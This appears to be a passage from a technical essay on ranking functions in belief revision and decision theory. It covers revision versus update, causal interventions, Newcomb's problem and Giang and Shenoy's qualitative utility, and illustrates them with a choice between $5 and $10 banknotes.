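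Häming and Peters's *Iterated Revisions in Large and Noisy State Spaces Using Ranking Functions* reports a later experiment on a sphere with 128 positions. The agent recognised its position by about 50 nearby features, each of which it detected with a certain probability, and it received a reward only at the goal. In results averaged over 500 runs of 200 episodes, plain Q-learning made no progress when the agent detected each feature 50 per cent of the time, and it still failed at 90 per cent. The agent with ranks learned in both cases. When every feature was always visible, plain Q-learning also improved, but more slowly than the agent with ranks.

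The ranks may not be the only cause of this. The agent that used them could also treat two descriptions as the same state if they shared a single visible feature, whereas the plain learner treated each new combination of features as a new state. An experiment that gave both agents the same test of similarity would separate the two effects.

These experiments show that an agent can maintain a ranking function while it learns, and that a poor revision rule can do real damage. They do not test expectations about rejected acts, because the ranks record only which action is best, not what the others would lead to. A filter could worsen the lack of feedback, because an action it excludes early produces no more data. The agent in the second experiment therefore sometimes ignored its filter. To save memory, that agent stored only worlds it had experienced or needed for a revision, and treated the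 rest as having infinite rank. If an agent choosing between the two notes did this and had never taken the $10, it would have no conditional ranks for that act.

### Taking the act on purpose

The direct remedy is exploration, which means occasionally taking an act the agent thinks is inferior. Suppose the agent with the spurious ranking sometimes takes a $10 note, always finds it genuine, and assumes the next one will be similar. If each good note counts as evidence of strength 1 against "take 10 and worthless", five of them raise that world's rank from 2 to 7. Since "take 10 and genuine" has rank 6, the agent now expects a genuine note. Garrabrant confirms that an agent using a logical inductor also learns to take the $10 almost always if it explores at a small fixed rate. He adds that exploring this way could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions, some of which include a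 very bad option.

The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, as *Embedded Agency* explains, it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. To prevent this, Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that the agent does something else if it becomes too sure of what it will do. An agent that follows this rule can't be as sure of its act as the one in the example, so the rule avoids the original problem partly by removing the certainty that caused it.

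An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from unpredictable exploration. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. A theft committed as a rare random experiment might be profitable, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it or might excuse it as an anomaly. But an applicant with a policy of stealing would not be hired. An agent that learned from its random thefts would therefore overestimate how well that policy works.

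Garrabrant describes a similar case with the $5 and $10 notes. The agent keeps the note it takes, and also receives a much larger reward if a predictor expected it to take the $5. The predictor knows only as much as the agent and cannot foresee when the agent will explore. Whenever the agent explores by taking the $10, it gets $5 more and the prediction stays the same, so it learns to take the $10 regularly. The predictor then comes to expect this, and the agent loses the larger reward.

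A genuine $10 banknote is worth the same whether an agent picks it up at random or chooses it deliberately, so random exploration can show the agent what a deliberate choice would yield. But when others respond to what they expect the agent to do, exploration shows only what happens when they don't expect the act.

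## Supposing one has acted and supposing one brings the act about

If an agent that was sure it would take the $5 found the $10 note in its hand, it would look for an explanation, which might change what it believes about the note or about itself. When the agent supposes the act by revision, it asks what it would believe if it learned that it had taken the $10, so it draws the same conclusions even though it hasn't taken the note.

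*Embedded Agency* describes a case where this does harm. An agent is confident that it almost always takes the left of two paths. It might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent that always goes left for this reason has made a mistake.

Suppose the agent gives "left and sane" rank 0, "right and insane" 2, "left and insane" 4 and "right and sane" 5. Then κ(right) is 2. Given that it goes right, "insane" has rank 2 − 2 = 0 and "sane" has rank 5 − 2 = 3, so the agent believes to degree 3 that it is insane.

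These ranks are not spurious in the way the bad ranking in the notes was, since an onlooker who shared them and saw the agent turn right would be correct to suspect damage. But the agent is choosing a path, and walking to the right does not damage circuits. It disbelieves to degree 2 that it is insane, and considering the other path gives it no reason to change this. Supposing by intervention preserves this disbelief, because the agent asks what would follow if something made it go right but left the causes of its behaviour as it believes them to be.

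### Learning about the world and changing it

Computer scientists encountered the same distinction in work on databases. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued that the AGM postulates suit revision but not update. Revision takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, while update keeps beliefs current when the world changes, for instance because Joe's salary goes up by 5 per cent or a robot moves something.

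Their argument rests on an example that Aravanis (2021) describes as their reason for proposing update. In the version in *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson 2022), Philippa looks into a dim room. She knows that either the book or the magazine is on the table and the other is on the floor, but can't see which is which. If she learns that the book is on the floor, she should conclude that the magazine is on the table. AGM revision gives this result, because the news is compatible with her beliefs and Preservation requires her to keep them. But if she supposes that something puts the book on the floor, she should have no opinion about where the magazine is, because it stays wherever it was.

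Update reaches the second answer by treating each world she thinks possible separately:

1. In the first world the book is already on the floor and the magazine is on the table. Nothing needs to change.
2. In the second world the book is on the table and the magazine is on the floor. The closest world with the book on the floor has both of them there.
3. Philippa then believes only what holds in both resulting worlds, which leaves the magazine's position open.

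*Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) credits Marianne Winslett with the idea of updating worlds one at a time. Katsuno and Mendelzon added a separate order of closeness for each world. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) still treats this world-by-world approach as the distinguishing feature of update.

Revision uses a single order of worlds, ranked by how much each would surprise the agent. Update uses a different distance, which is how much would have to change to get from one world to another. The agent on the path believes it is in the world "left and sane". In the least surprising world where it goes right, it is insane, but in the world where it goes right that differs least from "left and sane", it is still sane. Likewise, an agent that believes "take 5 and genuine" can update by "take 10" to reach "take 10 and genuine". This holds for both the spurious ranking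 and the sound one, because update does not use the ranks of the worlds it moves to.

The result now depends on which worlds count as close. For the note with the dye capsule, the right world to move to is one where the capsule has burst, even though a world with a clean note has more in common with the present one. The update postulates don't determine which worlds are close, just as the AGM postulates don't determine the order of spheres.

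*A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) concludes that update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in artificial intelligence. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi examined ten update operations. They found that most of them violate most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates, and they blame the postulates, with one exception.

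### Interventions on ranks

Goldszmidt and Pearl base closeness on causes, and their method also gives degrees. In their example, leaving a car's headlights on for twelve hours drains the battery. Someone who finds the battery dead therefore has reason to think the lights were left on, but someone who hears that a person deliberately drained it does not. Finding the battery dead is evidence about an unchanged world, whereas deliberately draining it interferes with the car's normal workings.

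Their method represents the normal workings as a causal network, a diagram with an arrow to each variable from its direct causes. For the agent on the path, it works as follows:

1. Draw the network. Here a single arrow runs from the agent's sanity to its path.
2. Rank the values of each variable, given its direct causes. Sanity has no causes in the diagram, so "sane" simply gets 0 and "insane" gets 2. If the agent is sane, going left gets 0 and going right gets 5. If it is insane, going right gets 0 and going left gets 2.
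3. Add these terms to find the rank of each world. For "left and insane", the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The other three sums also match the ranks above.
4. To suppose that the agent goes right, exclude the worlds where it goes left and delete the term for the path from the remaining sums.

Each term stands for a separate mechanism. An intervention overrules the mechanism that normally produces the act and leaves the others working. In symbols, a world where the agent goes right gets the new rank

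κ(world) − κ(right | the agent's sanity in that world)

whenever these ranks are finite. Revision subtracts κ(right) instead, which is the same number for every world.

| World | Old rank | After revision by "right" | Term for the path | After intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and sane | 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Right and insane | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

"Right and sane" had a high rank only because a sane agent would be unlikely to go right. Once an outside cause accounts for the turn, that reason no longer applies. The agent still believes that it is sane and disbelieves to degree 2 that it is insane.

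Goldszmidt and Pearl also describe an intervention as ordinary conditioning in a larger network. They give the act another cause, a variable that can force the act, prevent it, or have no effect, and condition on that variable forcing the act. Revision and update then become the same operation, applied to an observation in revision and to an action in update. If the agent has made observations before it acts, Goldszmidt and Pearl need a further assumption about what persists. They treat any change without a cause as surprising to some positive degree, so a banknote that a cashier has just tested and found genuine will normally still be genuine when the agent picks it up.

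Step 4 removes a term, so it works even for an act the agent disbelieves infinitely. Suppose the term for going right is infinite whether or not the agent is sane. The ranks conditional on going right are then undefined, but the network still contains the ranks 0 and 2 for sanity, which become the ranks of the two right-hand worlds after the intervention. For this to work, the agent must have stored the terms separately, including ranks for anything the act would cause. It can't recover those ranks from a list of worlds in which every case of the act has infinite rank.

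### What the arrows do for the two notes

The spurious ranking of the notes (0, 1, 6 and 2, in the usual order) fits two networks. In one, the state of the note influences the act. "Worthless" then has rank 1, and taking the $10 has rank 6 if the note is genuine and 1 if it is worthless. In the other, the act influences the state of the note.

| How the agent supposes "take 10" | Genuine | Worthless |
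|---|---|---|
| Revision | 4 | 0 |
| Intervention, note influences act | 0 | 1 |
| Intervention, act influences note | 4 | 0 |

With the first network, intervention removes the spurious expectation, and the agent expects a genuine note to degree 1. With the second, the expectation remains because the act has no causes in that diagram, and Goldszmidt and Pearl point out that acting on a variable without causes has the same effect on beliefs as observing it. The agent cannot tell from its ranks which network is right. It needs to know whether picking up a banknote can make it worthless, which a designer can check more easily than a rank of 6. With the sound ranking, which meets the independence condition, all three rows would give 0 for "genuine" and 3 for "worthless".

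The two kinds of supposition can also differ when an agent's habits are sensible, as with the agent that avoids notes smelling of fresh ink. If it has no opinion on whether a note is genuine and supposes by revision that it takes the note, it infers that the note is genuine. If it supposes this by intervention, it still has no opinion. Intervention gives the right answer if the agent is wondering whether to grab the note without smelling it, since its habit would then not have screened out forgeries.

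### Four theories of supposition

English marks a similar difference with grammar. If we suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, because we know that Kennedy was shot. If we suppose that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would probably have left Dallas unharmed. Philosophers call the first supposition indicative and the second subjunctive. Supposing by revision is indicative, and the Ramsey test uses this kind of supposition to interpret "if".

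Eva and colleagues compare a standard theory of each kind for plain belief and another for probability. Ranks fit between the two:

| Supposition | Plain belief | Ranks | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicative: one learns that the act is done | AGM revision | Conditional ranks | Conditional probability |
| Subjunctive: something brings the act about | Katsuno–Mendelzon update | Ranks after an intervention | Imaging |

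David Lewis's rule of imaging moves the probability of each excluded world to the closest world that remains. Goldszmidt and Pearl describe their intervention as the counterpart for ranks of a class of such rules. All the theories in the table make a minimal change, but by different measures. The indicative theories preserve as much as they can of the overall pattern of the agent's opinions, while the subjunctive ones move each world no further than necessary.

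Conditional probability, as defined by the usual ratio, fails when the act has probability 0, but imaging still works because it does not divide by the probability of the act. Imaging does require specifying which worlds are closest. An agent that is sure of what it will do could therefore avoid 0/0 either by changing the kind of supposition it makes or by switching from probabilities to ranks.

Eva and colleagues test whether the theories in each row belong together. They count a proposition as believed when its probability reaches some threshold above one half, and they require beliefs to be consistent and closed under logical consequence. Conditional probability then satisfies all eight AGM postulates if the threshold is no higher than about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. If the threshold is higher than that but below 1, Preservation can fail. Imaging satisfies all the postulates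 for update at any threshold if the agent's beliefs are also closed under the logic of subjunctive conditionals.

Theories from different rows do not fit together in this way. Conditional probability can violate the world-by-world postulate at any threshold below certainty, and imaging can violate Preservation at any threshold, including certainty. An agent that uses revision for its plain expectations and imaging for its probabilities could therefore expect an outcome while giving it a low probability.

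### Newcomb's problem

In some decisions the choice of supposition changes which act looks best. The most famous example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

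Suppose the agent is sure it will take both boxes. It gives "both and empty" rank 0, "one and full" 2, "both and full" 3 and "one and empty" 5. If it revises by "I take one box", "full" has rank 2 − 2 = 0 and "empty" has rank 5 − 2 = 3. It then believes to degree 3 that it would find $1 million.

To model the intervention, the network must include a common cause of the act and the box's contents, such as the agent's character, which the predictor studied. Forcing the act removes its dependence on the agent's character but does not affect the box's contents, since an action can affect only what lies downstream of it in the network. The ranks for the box therefore stay at 0 for empty and 2 for full.

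| Act supposed | Opaque box, by revision | Payoff if so | Opaque box, by intervention | Payoff if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Full, to degree 3 | $1,000,000 | Empty, to degree 2 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | Empty, to degree 3 | $1,000 | Empty, to degree 2 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by supposing that one has performed it, and causal decision theory by supposing that one brings it about. Eva and colleagues see the dispute between the two theories as one over which kind of supposition is relevant to choosing. *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013) uses the causal approach with ranking functions, since it models an agent's options as interventions on a causal network.

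With ordinary probabilities, evidential decision theory can't evaluate taking one box for an agent that gives that act probability 0, because the act's expected value is 0/0. Ranking functions make the value defined by letting the agent condition on an act it is sure it will not take. By the evidential standard, taking both boxes is a mistake that costs this agent $999,000, and the agent can work this out while remaining sure that it will take both.

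Causal theorists reply that the money is already in the box or not, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. Lewis objected that evidential decision theory recommends managing the news, that is, choosing acts because they would be good signs rather than because of their effects. The cosmic-ray case is a good example, since an agent that keeps left to avoid evidence that it is insane does not make itself any saner.

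Evidential theorists can answer that people who take one box usually leave with $1 million and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. An agent that knows this and still takes both boxes expects to do worse than those it considers irrational. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that the evidential theory is flawed, but they deny that Newcomb's problem shows this. They note that other theories, including functional decision theory, also recommend taking one box.

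In functional decision theory, the agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. In a causal network, this means intervening further upstream. If the program's output is a variable without causes, and both the act and the prediction depend on it, forcing the output to "one box" has the same effect as observing it. The agent again expects a full box to degree 3. *Embedded Agency* raises a related question about two robots that run the same code and have had the same experiences. Whether one robot should choose as if it controlled both depends on where it draws the boundary around itself. Intervening on one robot's act leaves the other's act unchanged, but intervening on their shared program changes both.

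Newcomb's problem is hard because the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. The value of the $10 note doesn't, so a causal theorist and an evidential theorist who both hold the sound ranking will agree about the note. In the cosmic ray case, going right is evidence that the agent is damaged, and the evidential theorist needs some way to keep that evidence from counting against the path. The agent could, for example, check its circuits first. If it becomes certain enough that it is sane, it will no longer infer damage from going right.

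### Ranking actions as well as states

An intervention specifies which act is performed, but real agents can be wrong about what they or others have done. *Belief Change with Uncertain Action Histories* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2015) handles this by ranking actions as well as states of the world. At each step, the agent has one ranking of what might have happened and another of what it observed. A history's rank is the sum of the ranks along it, and the agent believes the history with the lowest total.

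In their example, Bob leaves a cookie on his desk. Alice visits the desk first and Eve second. Trent, whom Bob trusts, then reports that someone has taken a bite. Bob thinks it most likely that nobody would touch the cookie. A bite by Alice during her visit has rank 1, because she and Bob have shared cookies before, and a bite by Eve during hers has rank 3. A mistaken report and a cookie that already had a bite out of it each have rank 9.

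| History | Total rank |
|---|---|
| Alice bites the cookie | 1 |
| Eve bites the cookie | 3 |
| Nobody bites it and Trent is wrong | 9 |
| It had a bite out of it from the start | 9 |

Bob concludes that Alice did it. A report about a state could change his mind about an action only because both have ranks on the same scale. The same comparison applies when someone believes a lamp is on, flips the switch and sees that the lamp is still on. They give up the weakest of three beliefs: that the lamp was on, that the flip worked, and that they saw correctly.

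Update and revision are both done by one operation, which adds a step to the history. To update, the agent adds a ranking of actions and an observation that favours no state. To revise, it adds an observation and a ranking of actions on which almost certainly nothing happened.

Adding ranks treats the steps as independent, and Hunter and Delgrande concede that actions often depend on one another. They also propose turning probabilities into ranks by subtracting them from a constant. Contrary to their claim, the history with the lowest total is then not always the most probable one, even if the steps are independent, because turning products into sums requires logarithms. For example, two steps with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1 can get a lower total than two steps with probability 0.3 each, although the first pair is less probable (0.06 against 0.09). Reading ranks as orders of magnitude, as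 Goldszmidt and Pearl do, avoids this error.

Hunter's *Ranking Functions for Belief Change* gives a simpler rule for a single uncertain action. For each combination of an earlier state and an action that leads to a given state, the rule adds their ranks, and the lowest sum is the given state's new rank. States that no possible action can produce get infinite rank. Suppose "genuine" has rank 0 and "worthless" has rank 3, while taking the $5 has rank 0 and taking the $10 has rank 2. The rule then produces the sound ranking. It cannot produce the spurious one unless the model includes an action that changes the note's condition.

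The rule also shows an ambiguity in the cosmic-ray case. Let the agent start out sane with rank 0 and insane with rank 4, and let there be three possible events:

- The agent walks left, with rank 0.
- A ray strikes, damages its circuits and sends it right, with rank 2.
- The agent walks right, with rank 5.

The lowest sums are 0 for "left and sane", 2 for "right and insane", 4 for "left and insane" and 5 for "right and sane", which are the original four ranks. But "I go right" now covers two events, and the agent can choose only one of them. If the agent supposes that it ends up on the right-hand path, the most likely explanation is the ray. If it supposes that it walks right, it believes that it is sane and disbelieves to degree 4 that it is insane. The earlier network gave only degree 2 because it allowed that the damage might already be present when the agent chose, whereas here the ray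 would have to strike in place of the choice.

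## Choosing between acts with ranks alone

An agent that supposes it takes the $10 note can work out what to expect and how firmly to expect it. To choose, it also has to compare that expectation with a sure $5. Expected utility makes such comparisons using probabilities, but the agent has only ranks. Giang and Shenoy (2000), in *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs*, devised a way to make them using ranks. They adapted the method of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which derives utilities from an agent's preferences between lotteries, by replacing the probabilities in the lotteries with ranks.

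### Lotteries with ranks

A lottery of this kind is a list of prizes with a rank for each. At least one prize has rank 0, because the agent cannot believe that it will get none of them. In a standard lottery, only the best and worst prizes are possible, so it can be written as a pair of ranks, with the best prize's rank first.

In the choice between the two notes, the best prize is $10 and the worst is nothing, so taking the $10 note is already a standard lottery. This lottery is (0, 3) for the agent with the sound ranking, because that agent disbelieves to degree 3 that it would end up with nothing. For the agent with the spurious ranking, it is (4, 0).

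The value of a standard lottery is its second number minus its first. The value is positive if the agent believes it will get the best prize, negative if it believes it will get the worst, and 0 if it suspends judgement. The value is therefore a qualitative utility, meaning a value on the same scale as ranks.

Giang and Shenoy assume that the agent's preferences obey six axioms:

1. The agent can put all the prizes in order of preference.
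2. A lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries is as good as the simple lottery it amounts to. Ranks add up along each route to a prize, and the prize gets the lowest total among its routes.
3. If two lotteries are equally good, the agent can swap one for the other inside a larger lottery without making it better or worse.
4. Every prize is as good as some standard lottery.
5. The agent can put all lotteries in order of preference, and the order is transitive.
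6. Of two standard lotteries, the agent prefers the one with the higher value.

The fourth axiom is demanding because values are whole numbers. Giang and Shenoy compare the standard lotteries to a fishing net stretched between the best and worst prizes. If a prize falls between two knots, the agent has to treat it as equal to one of them.

Suppose the agent is indifferent between a certain $5 and the standard lottery (0, 1), in which it believes to degree 1 that it will get $10. The $5 is then worth +1. A certain $10 is the lottery (0, ∞), and a certain $0 is (∞, 0).

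### The rule for any lottery

From the axioms, Giang and Shenoy derive a rule for the utility U of any lottery:

U(lottery) = the minimum, over all its prizes, of (rank of the prize + U(prize))

The agent adds the rank to both numbers in the prize's pair, then takes the minimum of the first numbers and the minimum of the second numbers. This calculation resembles expected utility, with addition in place of multiplication and the minimum in place of the sum.

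For example, suppose there is a third possibility for the $10 note, that it is torn and the bank will pay only $5 for it. The agent disbelieves to degree 1 that the note is torn.

| State of the $10 note | Rank | Utility of the prize | Rank + utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and whole, worth $10 | 0 | (0, ∞) | (0, ∞) |
| Torn, worth $5 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Worthless | 3 | (∞, 0) | (∞, 3) |
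| Minimum | | | (0, 2) |

The possibility of a tear lowers the note's value from +3 to +2. The agent values $5 as highly as a lottery in which it disbelieves to degree 1 that it will get nothing. A torn note therefore counts as another way to get the worst prize, with a total rank of 1 + 1 = 2, which makes it less far-fetched than a forgery.

The proof of the rule turns every lottery into a standard one. By axiom 4, each prize is as good as some standard lottery, and by axiom 3 the agent can put that lottery in the prize's place. Axiom 2 then reduces the resulting lottery to a single standard lottery. No lottery can be as good as two different standard lotteries, because the agent prefers one of the two by axiom 6, and its preferences would then violate axiom 5. Every lottery therefore has exactly one pair of numbers, and following these steps gives the rule.

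Giang and Shenoy also prove that no other assignment of pairs fits both the agent's preferences and the rule. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, one can choose the zero and the unit of utility freely, as with a temperature scale. In Giang and Shenoy's theory, the ranks fix both, so someone who doubles every rank must also double the value of the $5.

In Giang and Shenoy's example, a woman is planning a house in an earthquake zone. Earthquake intensity runs from 0 (no earthquake) to 12 (total destruction), and she has a rank for each level. She believes to degree 1 that an earthquake of intensity 4 will occur. She values an earthquake of intensity 3 at 0 and one of intensity 4 at −2. Her situation has a value of −1 under the rule, and Giang and Shenoy advise her to build a house that can withstand intensity 4. Under the maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst possible outcome,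 she would have to plan for intensity 12. An agent using maximin would also refuse the $10 note if a forgery was possible, however firmly it believed the note was genuine.

### The verdict on the two notes

Taking the $5 yields $5 whatever the other note is like, so it is worth +1 to both agents.

| Act | Sound ranking | Spurious ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Take 5 | (0, 1), or +1 | (0, 1), or +1 |
| Take 10 | (0, 3), or +3 | (4, 0), or −4 |
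| Better act | Take 10 | Take 5 |

The agent with the sound ranking was sure it would take the $5. It can now work out that this would be a mistake and change its mind. The calculation does not depend on how firmly it disbelieved that it would take the $10.

The agent with the spurious ranking is correct to take the $5, given what it expects. It would also leave the $10 note for any certain prize worth more than −4, even one worth −3. To this agent, that prize is as good as a lottery it believes it will lose.

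Since belief and value share a scale, a strong enough preference for safety can also stop the first agent from taking the $10. Suppose it values the $5 at +4, perhaps because it needs $5 for the bus home and has little use for more. Taking the $10 note is still worth +3, so the agent takes the $5, because it believes the $10 note is genuine but not firmly enough to risk its fare. If a cashier tests the note and the agent accepts "genuine" to firmness 5, the conditional rank of "worthless" rises from 3 to 5. Taking the $10 is then worth +5, so the agent takes it.

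Whether the agent would switch therefore depends on how firmly it believes the rejected note is genuine. At +1 the degree of belief must be above 1, and at +4 it must be above 4. Replacing the spurious ranks with sums, as described earlier, would still leave the second agent undecided when the $5 is worth +1, because that agent would believe the note genuine only to degree 1.

### Differences the scale leaves out

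If "genuine" and "worthless" both have rank 0 on the supposition that the agent takes the $10, the rule gives the pair (0, 0), so the act is worth 0 whatever the odds.

Ranks can hide differences between quite ordinary odds. Giang and Shenoy turn probabilities into ranks by counting the zeros that follow the decimal point, so every probability from 0.1 to 1 gets rank 0. A $10 note with a 0.9 chance of being genuine then has rank 0 for both "genuine" and "worthless", and so does one with a 0.2 chance. An agent that values $5 at +1 leaves both notes, although their expected values are $9 and $2. To tell them apart, it would need numerical odds within a rank.

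Utilities lose detail in the same way. If the agent values money in proportion to the amount, $5 is as good as an even chance of $10. Both outcomes of an even chance have rank 0, so the $5 is worth 0, and the agent is indifferent between it and the note with an expected value of $9. On this reading, an agent that values $5 at +1 regards it as more than nine tenths as good as $10. The verdicts on the sound and spurious rankings are the same whether the $5 is worth 0 or +1, since both values lie between −4 and +3.

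The rule can even leave the agent indifferent to a guarantee. Suppose the agent might also win $20, which becomes the best prize, and the agent now values a certain $10 at (0, 2). With the sound ranking, the $10 note is worth the minimum of (0, 2) and (∞, 3), which is also (0, 2). The agent is therefore indifferent between this note and one that the central bank has guaranteed, although the guaranteed note is never worse and could be better. Giang and Shenoy acknowledge that their scale cannot always make the distinctions that probabilistic utility can. An agent could break such ties with a further rule, such as preferring an option that is at least as good in every case and better in some.

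### Utilities as orders of magnitude

Judea Pearl had already combined ranks with utilities in 1993, in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*. He started from expected utility and kept only its orders of magnitude. If ε is a very small number, an event of rank k has a probability of about εᵏ, and an outcome with utility rating +i is worth about 1/εⁱ. Multiplying the two gives 1/εⁱ⁻ᵏ, so each degree of disbelief cancels one degree of value.

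To score an act, the agent makes three calculations:

1. Among the good outcomes, it finds the largest value of i − k, or 0 if none is positive. Call this n⁺.
2. Among the bad outcomes, with ratings of −i, it finds the largest value of i − k in the same way. Call this n⁻.
3. The score is n⁺ − n⁻, unless the two are equal and positive. The act is then ambiguous.

Suppose getting $10 has a rating of +2, getting $5 a rating of +1 and getting nothing a rating of 0. With the sound ranking, taking the $10 scores 2 − 0 = 2, which beats the score of 1 for taking the $5. With the spurious ranking, the rank of "genuine" is 4, so n⁺ is 0 and the agent takes the $5.

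A large enough prize would outweigh the spurious expectation. If the note were rated +6, it would score 6 − 4 = 2, and the agent would take it despite expecting a dud. Giang and Shenoy's theory can give the same result. If $10 is that much better than $5, the agent would value $5 no more than a lottery ticket that it disbelieves to degree 5 will win. The $5 would then be worth −5, less than the −4 of taking the note.

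Now suppose that anyone who tries to spend a forged note risks arrest, which is rated −5. With the sound ranking, n⁺ is 2 and n⁻ is 5 − 3 = 2, so taking the $10 is ambiguous. In a simpler version with three utility levels, Pearl suggests that a cautious agent could rate an ambiguous act as low as a disaster, but he also accepts other attitudes.

If arrest is rated −4 instead, n⁻ is 1 and the score is 2 − 1 = 1, which ties with the $5. Pearl's subtraction gets the sign right but can understate the size, and this tie does not fit the reasoning behind the rule. When ε is tiny, subtracting 1/ε from 1/ε² makes almost no difference, so the order of magnitude is still 2 and the agent should prefer the $10.

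Pearl uses these scores to interpret advice of the form "you ought to do A if C". The advice is right if, after observing C, doing A scores higher than what the agent expects as things stand. This comparison suits an agent that is sure of its act, because it expects to take the $5, which has a score of 1. Small gains do not count, because Pearl wanted "ought" to indicate a substantial improvement.

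He evaluates the act by intervention, so the choice of the agent with the spurious ranking depends on the causal network. The agent takes the $10, with a score of 2, if the state of the note influences the act, and takes the $5 if the act influences the note.

Observations can still change which act is best. In one of Pearl's examples, a robot complains that it is dark, and a second robot tells it to push the light switch up. When the first robot answers that the switch is already up, the second tells it to push the switch down. Darkness with the switch up is evidence that the switch works the wrong way round, and moving the switch would not change how it works.

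The designer has to specify what the agent can control, because the scores do not determine what counts as an option. For example, Pearl's rule supports taking an umbrella when it is cloudy, but it also supports stopping the rain if one has no umbrella.

The derivation also depends on reading ranks as orders of magnitude of probabilities. Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, calls this reading helpful as a formal analogy but very misleading about belief. He would bet his life on an event whose probability is infinitesimally less than 1, but not on most of his beliefs. This is a reason to prefer Giang and Shenoy's approach, since their axioms concern the agent's preferences and do not mention probability.

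### Pessimistic and optimistic rules

Dubois and Prade developed decision rules for possibility theory, which grades each outcome's possibility from 0 to 1. A rank of k corresponds to a possibility of (1/c)^k, for some constant c above 1. With c = 2, a rank of 0 becomes a possibility of 1, and a rank of 3 becomes 1/8.

The pessimistic rule takes the larger of each outcome's utility and 1 minus its possibility. The act's score is the smallest of these values, so a bad outcome lowers the score unless it is nearly impossible. The optimistic rule takes the smaller of each outcome's utility and its possibility, and the score is the largest of these values. Both rules put possibility and utility on a common scale, as Giang and Shenoy do with ranks.

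In the table, $10 has utility 1, $5 has utility 1/2 and nothing has utility 0.

| Option | Giang–Shenoy | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 10, sound ranking | +3 | 7/8 | 1 |
| Take 10, "genuine" and "worthless" both at rank 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Take 10, spurious ranking | −4 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Take 5 | +1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three rules agree on the sound and spurious rankings, but they differ when the agent has no opinion about the note. The pessimist then leaves it, as if sure it was worthless, and the optimist takes it, as if sure it was genuine. Giang and Shenoy's rule places this case between the sound and spurious ones because it depends on both the best and the worst prize.

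Giang and Shenoy object to the axiom behind the pessimistic rule, according to which more precise information always makes a prospect at least as good. An agent that obeys it must regard a sure loss of $1,000 as no worse than a lottery in which that loss and a gain of $1 million are equally possible. They agree that information is useful, but argue that a precise forecast of a loss is no reason to prefer the loss. They also doubt that people can classify themselves as optimists or pessimists before choosing a theory. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, by contrast, everyone uses the same rule, and an agent's utilities reflect its attitude to risk.

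In *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, Giang and Shenoy (2001) restate their theory in terms of possibilities and prove that the pessimistic and optimistic systems are special cases of it. The restated version takes the smaller of two possibilities instead of adding two ranks, as the original does, so it uses only the order of the possibilities.

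### Spohn's assessment

Spohn treats Giang and Shenoy's pairs as a disutility and a utility, at most one of which can be positive. The best outcome then always has infinite utility, which looks awkward. He answers that this means only that a standard lottery is as good as the best prize if it excludes the worst one, not that the best outcome has unlimited weight in a lottery. In the example, a certain $10 is (0, ∞), but the $10 note that the agent merely believes to be genuine is (0, 3).

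Spohn tries out the theory on an imagined academic who has a tenured, moderately satisfying job and is offered an exciting new job. The new job will lead to tenure if it goes well and to unemployment if it does not. Suppose the present job has a value of 0, the same as a lottery between tenure in the new job and unemployment when the academic has no opinion about which will result. The academic should then accept the offer if they believe they will succeed, decline it if they believe they will fail, and may do either if they suspend judgement.

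The present employer then offers a chance of promotion, with no risk to the current job. Let x be the utility of the promotion, which is positive but less than that of tenure in the new job. If the academic does not disbelieve that they would get the promotion, the value of staying is the smaller of x and their degree of belief that they would get it. They should move if their degree of belief that they would succeed in the new job is higher than that value.

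Suppose they believe to degree 3 that they would succeed and to degree 5 that they would get the promotion. If x is 2, staying is worth 2 and they should move. If x is 4, staying is worth 4 and they should stay. When x is 2, no amount of added confidence in the promotion makes a difference. In standard decision theory, a better chance of a promotion always makes staying more attractive. Spohn finds the recommendation plausible in this case but grants that recommendations in other cases may look quite implausible. He adds that it is hard to tell whether the theory or intuitions shaped by standard decision theory would be at fault.

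His main complaint is that nobody has developed such theories far enough to judge them. Giang and Shenoy work through one small example, and the literature on possibility theory that he cites contains no examples. He would like to see textbook problems in statistics and planning translated into ranks, and he does not know how to do game theory with them. He has also found little debate about whether the axioms are reasonable. People trust standard decision theory partly because it gives sensible answers in complicated situations, and the alternatives have not yet been tested in this way. He concludes that people should work on these theories rather than discard them.

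### Adding disbelief and regret

Spohn tried a different combination in *Defeasible Normative Reasoning* (2020), which concerns obligations. He adds two rankings, one for how strongly a norm counts against each world and one for how strongly the agent disbelieves that world. Huber suggested essentially the same formula to him and called the result "anticipated regret", since the first ranking records only how bad things are. Spohn points out in his summary on the University of Konstanz's list of his publications that this requires ranks, because two mere orders of worlds cannot be added.

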